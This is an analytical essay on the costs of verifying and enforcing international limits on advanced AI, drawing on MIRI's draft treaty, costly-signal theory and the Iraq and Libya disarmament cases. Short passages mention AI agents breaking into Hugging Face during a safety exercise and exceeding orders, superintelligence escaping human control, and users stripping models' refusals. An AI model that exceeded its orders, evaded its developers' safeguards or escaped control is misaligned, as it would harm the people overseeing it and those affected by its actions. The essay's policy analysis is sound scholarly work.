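Inspectors' salaries are a small part of the burden of verification. A larger part is the conflict between proving compliance and keeping the inspected state secure. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. The arms races involved account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries. In many cases, no level of inspection is both strict enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

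Suppose inspections that would satisfy the leading state would also show it where to strike, and the rival counts that added danger as a loss of 60. The least the rival would accept then rises from 50 to 110. If it counts the danger as a loss of 150, its minimum becomes 200, more than the 190 the leading state would offer. The two governments then cannot reach an agreement, even though the rival would stop its program for enough compensation.

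Iraq had good reason for this fear. American officials wanted lists of Iraq's former weapons facilities, and the Iraqis thought the lists could just as well be used to choose bombing targets. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspectors' equipment to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services.

AI inspections could create a similar danger. MIRI's draft agreement would require every country to gather its larger groups of AI chips in declared buildings. MIRI points out that concentrated chips are easier to watch and easier to disable if their owner breaks the agreement. A rival would therefore have to tell its strongest adversary where its data centres are and make them more vulnerable to attack.

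The leading state has secrets to protect as well. Under the draft, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. The leading state's methods are probably more advanced, so it has more to lose from a leak. The draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but they could still remember a useful idea.

Some checks would reveal less. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables. This would prevent large-scale training but permit ordinary use, and inspectors wouldn't need to read what the chips were processing. Devices built into the chips might eventually allow remote checks. Drawing on estimates by Onni Aarne and colleagues, MIRI expects that developing devices that could resist tampering by a government will take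 another two to five years. Until then, it thinks inspectors would need continuous physical access.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons programs have distinctive facilities, but the same AI may serve an army and a bank, so inspectors would have to examine both military and commercial secrets to find the military uses. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts and to markets closed to nonmembers.

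This could lower the cost of verification for a government worried mainly about AI weapons. It would help much less if the danger were the existence of a very capable system, because a civilian label would not stop the system from escaping control or its owner from using it militarily in a crisis.

### Limits on the leading state

MIRI's draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which MIRI thinks could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and both would be subject to its limits. The draft sorts training runs by the total computing they use:

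| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only listed techniques and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computation as the upper limit to train its V3 model, released in 2024. People could keep using models that already exceed the limit, but nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to improve one.

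Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building within 120 days. MIRI chose this number because 16 H100s need about a week to reach the lower training threshold but two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would monitor how owners used the chips. If they could not establish that a use was permitted, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared building.

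The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because limits on computing would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train the same system with less computing. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place American and Chinese auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ about 5,000 researchers. It admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers might go undetected.

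According to MIRI, an agreement would mean that the United States gives up its lead in AI and the benefits of more capable systems, risks leaks of sensitive information, and imposes losses on its industry and financial markets. MIRI adds that tracking chips and researchers would give governments powers they could abuse. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so they would bear much of the loss. If the government had to seize their chips to consolidate them, the US Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

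Whether these limits are a sacrifice depends on why the leading state wants an agreement. A government that fears a stronger China but trusts its own developers would see them as a large sacrifice. A government that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, no matter who builds it, would gain from stopping its own program, and MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the limits. The draft acknowledges that neither the United States nor China is currently worried enough to sign it.

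Accepting limits can also make other parts of the agreement easier for the leading state. If it stops at the same point as its rival, it cannot use a later breakthrough against the rival, so it has less need to prove its good intentions. If it continues while asking the rival to stop, it keeps its lead but has to convince the rival that it will never exploit the growing gap.

### Enforcement after consent

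MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, developers in another country might catch up in a couple of years. The leading state would therefore still have to prevent other programs after reaching an agreement with its main rival, but it would have the rival's help.

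The draft relies first on restricting sales of AI chips and equipment to nonmembers. Members could buy chips and use them under supervision, which gives countries a reason to join. To catch cheating members, the draft adds intelligence gathering, protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Twenty inspections would easily cover the two alarms in the earlier example with 950 declared sites, but would be far too few for the roughly 200 alarms that 10,000 undeclared sites would produce at a 2% false-alarm rate.

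The agreement's governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a ruling that it had broken the agreement. Refusing an inspection would arouse suspicion but would not reveal what was at the site. Both governments would keep their own intelligence operations for this reason, so the leading state could not expect to save much on them.

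Article XII permits force as a last resort against any state or group trying to build superintelligence, including states that never joined. It lists cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker would have to limit itself to stopping the program, state publicly its targets and its conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate for a measured attack, and the council would review it afterwards.

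MIRI includes this article because it thinks one violation could be fatal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can survive a few nuclear states outside it, but on MIRI's assumptions a treaty against superintelligence could not survive even one actor building it. Sanctions might take years to work, and a government that expected to benefit from superintelligence might accept them. MIRI prefers to state the threat of force openly, to strengthen deterrence and to define when members may act on it.

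Consent changes more for members than for outsiders. A member has accepted the rules in advance, knows what would provoke an attack and has promised not to treat a justified attack as aggression, so escalation should be less likely. A country that refused to join has agreed to none of this, and attacking it would be suppression in the sense used here. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and most international lawyers reject a right to use force against a danger that is not imminent. The council's review might not restrain the strongest members either, since the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

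### The price of being doubted

A rival values a promise according to how likely it thinks the leading state is to keep it. If the rival would accept no less than 50 and fully believes the promise, the leading state has to promise 50. If the rival sees only a 25% chance of receiving the benefits, the leading state has to promise 200, which is more than the agreement would be worth to the leading state in the earlier example.

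Patell and Guest examine how a state with overwhelmingly powerful AI could convince others that it would not threaten their survival. Its promise has to hold despite both difficulties described at the start, which they call the *power-shift problem*, in which today's penalties lose their force, and the *type-shift problem*, in which the state's intentions change.

One solution is to send a *costly signal*, an action that would be too expensive for a state that did not mean what it promised. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

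| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to abandon | Embarrassment may matter little to a dominant state |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | An expensive mobilisation of troops | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay it too |
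| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | The sum may have to be enormous |

A sunk cost fails to reassure a rival because an aggressive government would pay any amount that a peaceful one would. Suppose war now would cost the leading state 100. A peaceful government would spend up to 100 to reassure its rival and avoid that war. An aggressive government would spend up to 1,100, because it would avoid the same loss and also hopes to gain 1,000 by dominating the rival later. The rival therefore can't tell from the spending which kind of government it faces.

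Tying hands can work in this example if the leading state would lose more by breaking its promise than the 1,000 it would gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to its reputation would be a large enough loss. Voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the state.

A reducible cost avoids some of these problems because the state would lose something tangible if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could respond to a broken promise by seizing or destroying the chips. The United States could leave them there indefinitely, so there would be no repayment date after which it was free to attack. But the chips might be worth too little to restrain a much richer United States. It might also be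 able to take them back by force before the host could react.

Changes to institutions are less ambitious. The United States could require its president to consult Congress before a first strike, appoint officials with a record of restraint, or train its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Laws tend to outlast the officials who pass them, so they address the type-shift problem better than appointments do. Each measure would be weak alone, but Patell and Guest think several combined might reassure an adversary that was already uncertain about the danger.

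That uncertainty could make the task much easier. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the leading state would obtain one if it were, and a 20% chance that the leading state would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The chance of all three is 3%. If the rival would lose 5,000 in that event and could prevent it with a war in which it would lose 100, it would fight if the chance were above 2%. If the leading state reassured the rival about its intentions enough to cut the 20% to 10%, the overall chance would fall to 1.5% and peace would be the rival's better choice, even though some of its fear remained.

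The leading state may not have to reassure a rival forever. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years mainly needs to believe it will be safe until then.

### Giving up the ability to break a promise

A *foreclosure guarantee* is an action that makes it difficult or impossible for the leading state to do what it has promised not to do. For example, the state could build AI that lacks the capabilities needed to overpower a rival, or AI that would refuse to help overpower one even when ordered to. If the rival could confirm that the guarantee worked, changes in the leading state's power or intentions would matter much less.

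Engineers do not know how to provide such a guarantee. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's internal settings can cheaply remove its refusals. An AI that refuses to attack might still help invent a weapon that works without it, or help build a successor that does not refuse. Preventing all of this could mean giving up much of the scientific research that makes advanced AI valuable.

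The rival would have to verify that the leading state's known systems were safe and that it had no secret ones. This could require the rival to examine the leading state's models and track large amounts of its computing power. The leading state would then have to accept the same exposure that makes a rival reluctant to admit inspectors.

Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, or that would stop working inside a rival's territory. These would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and each side would have reason to look for ways to deceive them. Another possibility is an automatic penalty, such as cutting the power to military data centres if sensors detected a first strike. The procedure for restoring UN sanctions under the 2015 Iran agreement is a partial precedent. However, a false alarm could be disastrous if the penalty disabled a country's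 defences.

### Saddam Hussein and the lifting of sanctions

A threat can change a state's behaviour only if that state thinks compliance will end the punishment. In the 1990s, after the Gulf War, the Security Council tied the lifting of sanctions on Iraq to its disarmament. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based partly on recordings of Saddam's private meetings, argues that he disarmed but increasingly believed that the sanctions would continue whatever he did. It calls this the assurance dilemma.

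Saddam at first ordered his scientists to resume centrifuge work. He changed course in 1991 under the threat of renewed war. He secretly destroyed his banned weapons and told inspectors only about programs he thought they had already discovered. His advisers feared that a full confession would give the United States a pretext to attack. By August he was complaining to them that he had surrendered everything and received nothing, "not even a piece of bread". In November 1993 he accepted long-term monitoring, which Iraq had resisted for two years. He hoped sanctions would then end at once, but they did not.

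France and Russia wanted to relax the sanctions gradually as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programs, defected and revealed much of what Iraq had hidden. Iraq then led inspectors to boxes of documents on Kamil's chicken farm. This convinced many foreign officials that Iraq was very good at hiding things, and other governments trusted it less even though it had disclosed far more than before. The CIA concluded years later that Iraq had been genuinely trying to come clean.

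American statements supported Saddam's view that the sanctions would stay. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said her government disagreed with countries that wanted to lift them once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998, and that October a new law made removing Saddam's government official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Rolf Ekéus, who led the inspectors until 1997, later said that their strategy required a credible prospect of ending sanctions, and that lifting them was politically impossible for American leaders.

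This account differs from Coe's, in which the main obstacle was that Iraq could not commit itself to staying disarmed. Both accounts can be true. American officials had good reason to expect cheating from a government that had hidden a bomb program, so they were unwilling to promise relief, which gave Iraq less reason to be open. Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraqi officials feared angering Saddam with new disclosures, even when he had authorised them, so better American promises might not have produced full disclosure.

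The recordings are stronger evidence than Saddam's speeches, although a dictator may also perform for his advisers. *Sanctions with Inspectors* concedes that the assurance dilemma cannot explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 even though its leaders had little hope of reward.

Gradual relief of the kind France and Russia favoured might have tested both governments' intentions with less at risk. If the leading state releases a small benefit after each verified step, neither side has to trust the other with everything at once, and each loses less if the other breaks a promise. This works less well for a concession that a state can make only once, such as surrendering its last means of building a weapon.

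### Libya after 2003

Libya at first received much of what it had been promised. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it was still years from a weapon. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Within weeks, American aircraft were flying the nuclear equipment to Tennessee. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

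Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), attribute the agreement with Libya to a combination of credible pressure, reciprocal steps and limited demands. The negotiators made clear that they wanted Gaddafi to change his policies, not give up power. He could therefore expect to benefit from complying, whereas Saddam could not by the late 1990s. The negotiators also had to offer little, consistent with the formula for a minimum offer, because Libya's program had little chance of success and the sanctions were expensive for Libya.

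The agreement was still imperfect. Gaddafi complained that the rewards were too small, and in 2009 he delayed a shipment of enriched uranium to Russia for about a month. After his fall, the new government found chemical weapons that he had never declared.

In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked a popular uprising, and the Security Council authorised other states to protect civilians. The United States, Britain and France led a bombing campaign that helped the rebels win, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October. The governments that bombed him had never promised to save him from a revolt, and they could cite his threats against Benghazi to justify the campaign. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm will care more about what happened to Gaddafi than about the wording of the promise.

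Both of Patell and Guest's problems appear in this case. Washington and London had new leaders, who faced a crisis their predecessors had not considered. The balance of power had also shifted against Libya, which had surrendered a possible future deterrent while its partners kept their air forces. The sanctions relief of 2004 had shown what the earlier leaders wanted, but it did not restrain the later ones. How much the bargain weakened Gaddafi is uncertain, because his struggling program might not have produced a bomb by 2011.

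The bombing of Libya damaged the credibility of Western promises, mostly in negotiations with other countries. Days after it began, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 agreement as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. North Korea had already tested two nuclear weapons and probably meant to keep them anyway, so Libya's fate may have given it a way to justify keeping them more than a reason to do so. The argument was still useful to North Korea in 2018, when John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament in late April. In May, North Korea's government objected to the comparison and threatened to cancel its leader's planned summit with Donald Trump.

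## Whether overwhelming superiority makes acquiescence unnecessary

A state far enough ahead might hope to avoid the burdens of an agreement by stopping rival programs itself, without their governments' consent. No state is that far ahead today, so this section is mostly reasoning about a hypothetical state, with some evidence from governments that ruled unwilling people.

The argument that even such a leader would benefit from acquiescence has four premises and a conclusion:

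1. A state can restart a program that someone else has stopped.
2. Prevention therefore has to last as long as the state wants to build.
3. Prevention costs less when the target and third states do not resist.
4. Superiority lowers this cost, but not to zero.
5. Acquiescence therefore keeps some value, however superior the leading state is.

Overwhelming superiority can reduce the value of acquiescence below its price. In the earlier example, suppression costs 100 a year, or 2,000 in total. Suppose it would cost only 30 a year if nobody resisted. Acquiescence then saves 70 a year, which is worth 1,400 in total, so the leading state would gain by paying 1,000 for it. If superior AI cuts both costs by 99%, to 1 and 0.3, acquiescence saves 0.7 a year, worth 14 in total. The conclusion that acquiescence has value still holds, but the leading state should now refuse to pay even 50 for it.

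The conclusion also does not follow from premise 4 alone, because acquiescence saves only the part of the cost that resistance causes. If a satellite network costs 20 a year whether or not anyone hides from it, a rival's cooperation does not make it cheaper. If that were the only cost left, premise 4 would be true but acquiescence would be worth nothing. The argument therefore works only if resistance itself remains expensive, or at least dangerous, for a vastly superior state.

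### Removing the government that wants to build

The nuclear record mostly supports premise 1. Iraq and Iran recovered from attacks on their programs, while Syria, which had relied on foreign designers, did not. AI programs look more like Iraq's, because researchers publish much of the knowledge and a copy of a trained model can survive an attack. A state can also restart by taking another country's work. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and a government that had fallen behind the United States could do the same.

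Conquest might end a rival's wish to build advanced AI, and with it the need for prevention. Germany and Japan both studied nuclear weapons during the Second World War, and neither has built one since the Allies defeated and occupied them. But both later accepted their position in return for American protection and access to a prosperous trading system. Regime change worked there partly because it led to consent, and it did not end the expense, since American troops are still in both countries eighty years later.

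An occupier without consent has to keep enforcing its rules. *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, 2019) describes research on Iraq after the invasion, which found that reasonable public services were not enough to make people trust the government. People judge services by what they expected, and they have reason to be wary of gifts from a state they regard as alien. The paper also mentions the American South after the Civil War, where the Union had won completely but many white Southerners saw the national government as an alien ruler, and the Ku Klux Klan used violence to impose its own values.

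A new government may also want what the old one wanted. Iran's nuclear program began under the Shah and continued under the revolutionaries who overthrew him. If a country wants advanced AI because it fears a dominant power, replacing its leaders doesn't remove the reason for that fear.

### Defences that would make suppression unnecessary

Premise 2 assumes that a rival's finished system would be dangerous. But a leading state with good enough defences could let rivals finish their systems. Even at 40 a year, those defences would cost less than suppression at 100.

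How well defences could work depends on the danger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they are exposed to better sensors and weapons. He expects cyberattack and cyberdefence to improve sharply together, with an unclear net effect. He is more worried about biological weapons. If AI let anyone design a deadly and infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try, and everyone else would have to hope that AI was equally good at vaccines.

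Defences protect a state least against loss of control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a superintelligence beyond human control might dominate the international order. A leading state that takes this possibility seriously cannot rely on defences built to stop human enemies. It would have to prevent such a system from existing anywhere, including in its own laboratories.

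A strong defence can also make other states want new weapons more, because a country that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack. According to Fearon, Russia's worries about American missile defence and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would approach underwater. A defence against current threats might therefore encourage a rival to build an AI that could find a way around it.

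### Obedience from fear

Few people would deny that a cooperative target is easier to police. The harder objection to premise 3 is that fear also produces cooperation. A vastly superior state could frighten everyone with little effort, and it would then have all the acquiescence it needed without offering anything in return for consent.

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), argued that even a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone. One man's own strength does not reach far, so people fear a tyrant only because others obey him. The governed always outnumber their rulers, who "have nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome could drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but his guards had to believe that his rule served their interests or that he had a right to command.

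Hume argues that a sultan can drive his subjects against their will but must persuade his guards. A rival state is in the position of the subjects, so the argument does not show that a leading state needs its rival's consent. The leading state's guards are its own soldiers, intelligence officers and engineers, along with the foreign governments whose factories and ports it relies on. For the American chip controls, these include the governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Superiority over China does not in itself secure their help, though it may make them more afraid to refuse.

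Levi's work on taxation and military service suggests what consent might add to fear. She calls compliance *quasi-voluntary* when the law requires it but people comply because they have confidence in the government and feel obliged to obey. She distinguishes three conditions behind what looks like the same obedience:

- People who think a government is neither trustworthy nor legitimate obey only if it coerces them.
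- People who think it is trustworthy obey if they believe it will make free riders obey too.
- People who think it is both trustworthy and legitimate obey without coercion, whatever others do.

Suppose 100 states could build advanced AI, and watching and deterring a state that obeys only from fear costs 1 unit a year. If all 100 obey only from fear, the total is 100 units a year. If 70 would hold back as long as the others did, and occasional checks on each of them cost 0.1 units a year, the total falls to 37. Those 70 would still need to see the leading state stop the other 30, because each government has less reason to build advanced AI if it knows its neighbours cannot. Their consent therefore depends on enforcement, which a superior state may be good at providing.

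The leading state's own program is the difficulty, because if the state keeps building while it stops everyone else, it is the largest free rider in the system and nobody can make it comply. Levi considers a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, is relatively fair in making and enforcing decisions, and delivers what people expect of it. A leading state that exempted itself could share AI's benefits generously and still be unfair by this standard.

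The evidence for Levi's view comes from citizens. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) accept that a government can rule by coercion alone, but argue that it must then devote enormous resources to surveillance and punishment. They analysed interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries and found that people who saw their government as trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. The survey measured stated willingness, not whether anyone paid their taxes. Governments also differ from taxpayers because they have armies and no authority above them. The analogy between citizens and states probably fits the many smaller states that would have to report chips or search cargo better than it fits a great power that expects to gain from cheating.

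Fear also hides what people think. Levi cites the economist Timur Kuran's finding that a regime's real standing may become clear only while people are overthrowing it. A leading state that relies on fear cannot easily tell a government that has lost interest in AI from one that is waiting for an opportunity, so it cannot safely watch either less closely. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it kept containing Iraq without knowing that Iraq had disarmed.

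### Enforcement by machines

Automation is the most serious objection to premise 4. AI systems might read every satellite image and intercepted message, locate each hidden group of chips, and disable it with a cyberattack or a small drone. Once the leading state had built such a system, finding and disabling one more site would cost little more than the electricity, so the number of possible sites would hardly matter, even if it grew every year.

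Machines could also remove Hume's constraint that a ruler must win over the guards. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a head of state or the leader of an AI project might create a "singularly loyal" AI workforce, possibly in control of robot and drone armies. If robots also ran the chip factories, the ruler would need fewer foreign suppliers.

A working system of this kind would take time to build. Fearon points out that even a brilliant idea for a weapon requires factories, production methods and thousands of decisions inside an armed force. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, expects that militaries and major economies would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. The leading state would need acquiescence during these delays, but the delays would not make that need permanent.

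Errors are a more lasting problem. Suppose the system checks 10 million sites a year and wrongly disables one in a million, or 10 a year. If each mistake has a 0.1% chance of starting a war that would cost 50,000, the expected cost is 500 a year, five times what suppression cost before automation. Low running costs could make this worse by encouraging the leading state to attack on weaker evidence. Mueller observes that if an attack costs almost nothing, there is little reason to refrain even when the chance of success is tiny.

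If other governments had accepted the system, they could report a mistake, demand compensation and expect to get it. Suppose this cut the chance of war from each mistake to 0.001%. The expected cost would fall from 500 to 5 a year, so acquiescence would save 495 a year, worth 9,900. That is about seven times the saving in the example without automation. The figures are invented, and a system that made one-thousandth as many mistakes would reverse the result. The figures show only that automation can make acquiescence more valuable if it replaces wages with a risk of war.

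Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect mistakes. AI abilities develop unevenly, so a system that is excellent at most tasks may miss something a person would grasp at once. They cite Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made errors in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Human supervisors may also trust a machine too much when they have little time to check it. Rendall and colleagues accept, however, that AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions.

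Opponents can also deliberately cause errors. Researchers have repeatedly found inputs that make leading AI systems misbehave. A rival that understood the enforcement system could try to make its own chips look like an ordinary office network, or make a hospital's computers look like a forbidden training cluster. If the leading state attacked the hospital, other governments would turn against it.

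The leading state would also have to trust its own AI agents not to exceed their orders. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Enforcement agents would have permission to break into foreign computers, so a similar lapse could look to the victim like an act of war. Requiring a person to approve each attack would reduce this danger, but it would restore much of the cost per case that automation was supposed to remove.

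### Whether AI would defeat nuclear deterrence

Some targets could respond to enforcement with nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that these weapons changed international politics because they let a weak state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to coerce it into stopping its weapons program.

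He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose such a war would cost either side 50,000. If stopping a rival program is worth 300 to the leading state, it should accept a risk of at most 0.6%. If losing the program would cost the rival 1,000, the rival should accept up to 2%, so it can outbid a much stronger opponent. But if the leading state thought the program threatened its own survival and valued stopping it at 5,000, it would accept up to 10% and could outbid the rival.

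AI could protect the leading state from a rival's nuclear weapons by enabling a first strike that destroyed them all, or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and destroy them at almost the same time. If the rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, there is an 87% chance that at least one survives. Even at 99.9% per launcher, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives, and a single missile can destroy a city.

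Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The rival could also add decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer. A cyberattack on the rival's communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The rival could also make the cyberattack harder by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and using codes printed on paper.

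He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably or fly with large numbers of decoys, and a state can deliver a bomb without a missile. He suggests that if smugglers can bring large quantities of drugs into a country, they could also bring in a small nuclear device. And if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, he notes, countries could move their missile submarines to large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, where enemy forces hunting them could not reach.

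Other researchers share his doubts. Patell and Guest cite Coates, who concludes that AI is unlikely to give one state a decisive strategic advantage because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold.

Fearon's case is weaker over short periods. He accepts that AI might improve the chances of a first strike against forces deployed as they are now, and that the effort to restore deterrence could be costly and dangerous. If AI advanced very quickly, a rival might not have time to move submarines or build decoys. He also makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds. He declines to argue against claims of unlimited power, because no policy could protect anyone from it. That is sensible in a policy debate, but it leaves open what a superintelligence could do.

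Even unfounded fears could make suppression more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government worried about losing its nuclear forces might be quick to use them in a crisis. A leading state that did not intend to attack those forces could still frighten their owner by breaking into nearby computer networks to look for forbidden AI.

Nuclear weapons, however, mainly deter invasion and large attacks. China's arsenal has not stopped the United States from withholding chips, and it might not deter sabotage that disabled a few machines at a time. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and some others have nuclear-armed allies. A vastly superior leading state could enforce its rules on the rest with much less fear of retaliation, so premise 4 is weakest for those states.

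### A leader too rich to notice the expense

Advanced AI might also make the leading state so rich that the cost of suppression no longer matters. If its yearly income rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000 while suppression still cost 100, suppression's share of that income would fall from 1% to 0.01%. On this view, the state would have no reason to spend years negotiating to save so little.

The same growth also makes an agreement more affordable. If benefits and inspections cost 30 a year, their share falls from 0.3% to 0.003%. A government that would not notice spending 100 would not notice spending 30, and it could easily offer 300. Greater wealth reduces the burden of both policies in the same proportion, so by itself it is not a reason to prefer either.

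Greater wealth may not reduce the leading state's burden as much as the example suggests. A rival may demand a larger payment if the leading state is much richer. If AI makes many countries richer, more of them will be able to afford forbidden programs, and the leading state will have more programs to monitor. Fearon also argues that economic growth gives a state little military leverage over a nuclear-armed adversary, because a larger budget does not make its cities less vulnerable.

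Once money is plentiful, the choice depends more on harms that money does not remove, such as deaths, a nuclear war or an undetected dangerous system. A sabotage campaign is more likely to start a war, while an agreement with poor inspections is more likely to miss a hidden program. A rich leading state could reduce the risk of missing a program by paying for both thorough inspections and its own intelligence service. It would be harder to reduce the risk of escalation with money, because that risk depends partly on how the rival reacts.

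Great wealth could also make a government careless. A leading state that barely notices what it spends on suppression has little reason to ask whether a program is still dangerous. Most of the harm from suppression would fall on people in the target country, who would lose income and perhaps medicines, and their losses would not appear in the leading state's budget.

### What superiority does to the bargain

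Superiority reduces what the leading state would pay for consent. It also reduces what a rival can demand, unless the rival comes to want its own system more, as protection against the leader. The table extends the earlier bargaining example, in which a successful rival program would cost the leading state 300, building costs the rival 30, and suppression costs the rival another 20.

| Situation | Value of success to the rival | Chance of success | Cost of suppression to the leading state | Most the leading state would pay | Least the rival would accept |
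|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lead | 200 | 50% | 40 | 190 | 50 |
| Overwhelming lead | 200 | 5% | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Overwhelming lead, frightened rival | 1,200 | 5% | 5 | 20 | 10 |

If the system is still worth only 200 to the rival, the leading state's overwhelming lead makes the rival's program a bad investment, and the rival should stop without payment. A frightened rival would accept 10 to stop, and the leading state would pay up to 20, so they can still agree if the rival believes the offer. If the rival sees only a 25% chance of being paid, it needs a promise of 40, which is more than the leading state would pay, so they cannot agree.

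The power-shift problem gives the rival good reason to doubt any such promise. Patell and Guest add that nobody has held so much power before, so officials' past behaviour is a poor guide, and a rival may assume that they would use that power aggressively.

Automation could weaken the promise further. Human soldiers and officials can refuse an order, leak a plan or resign, so a rival can take some comfort from knowing that its enemy's leaders depend on them. Leaders with perfectly obedient machines would depend on people much less, so the technology that lets a state do without its rival's consent would also remove one reason for the rival to trust it.

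Distrust might even end the attempt to bargain. *A State of Trust* (Levi, 1996) measures trust by how little people spend on checking and enforcing a deal. But Levi notes that they also spend little when they are certain of betrayal, because they make no deal. Checking is most worthwhile when the outcome is uncertain. A rival might work hard to negotiate inspections and guarantees with a moderately stronger state. If that state were invincible, the rival might refuse to talk, or sign whatever it was offered and hide what it could.

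The leading state would still have some reasons to keep its word. Patell and Guest argue that the damage to its reputation would be small but not zero, because a state that broke its promises would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have surpassed its rivals peacefully. Regular diplomacy would provide fresh evidence of its intentions, although assurances are easy to give. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments. If anyone could build and verify an AI that reliably refused to violate another country's sovereignty, it would restore some of the restraint that human guards provide.

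A state that expects to become much stronger may therefore get better terms by bargaining early, while other countries can still punish it for breaking a promise. There is some precedent for a strong state giving up an advantage to make war less likely. Patell and Guest note that, at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war. An early agreement would require larger concessions, however, because a rival that still thinks it can catch up, as China may have in 2026, will want more in return for giving up the attempt.
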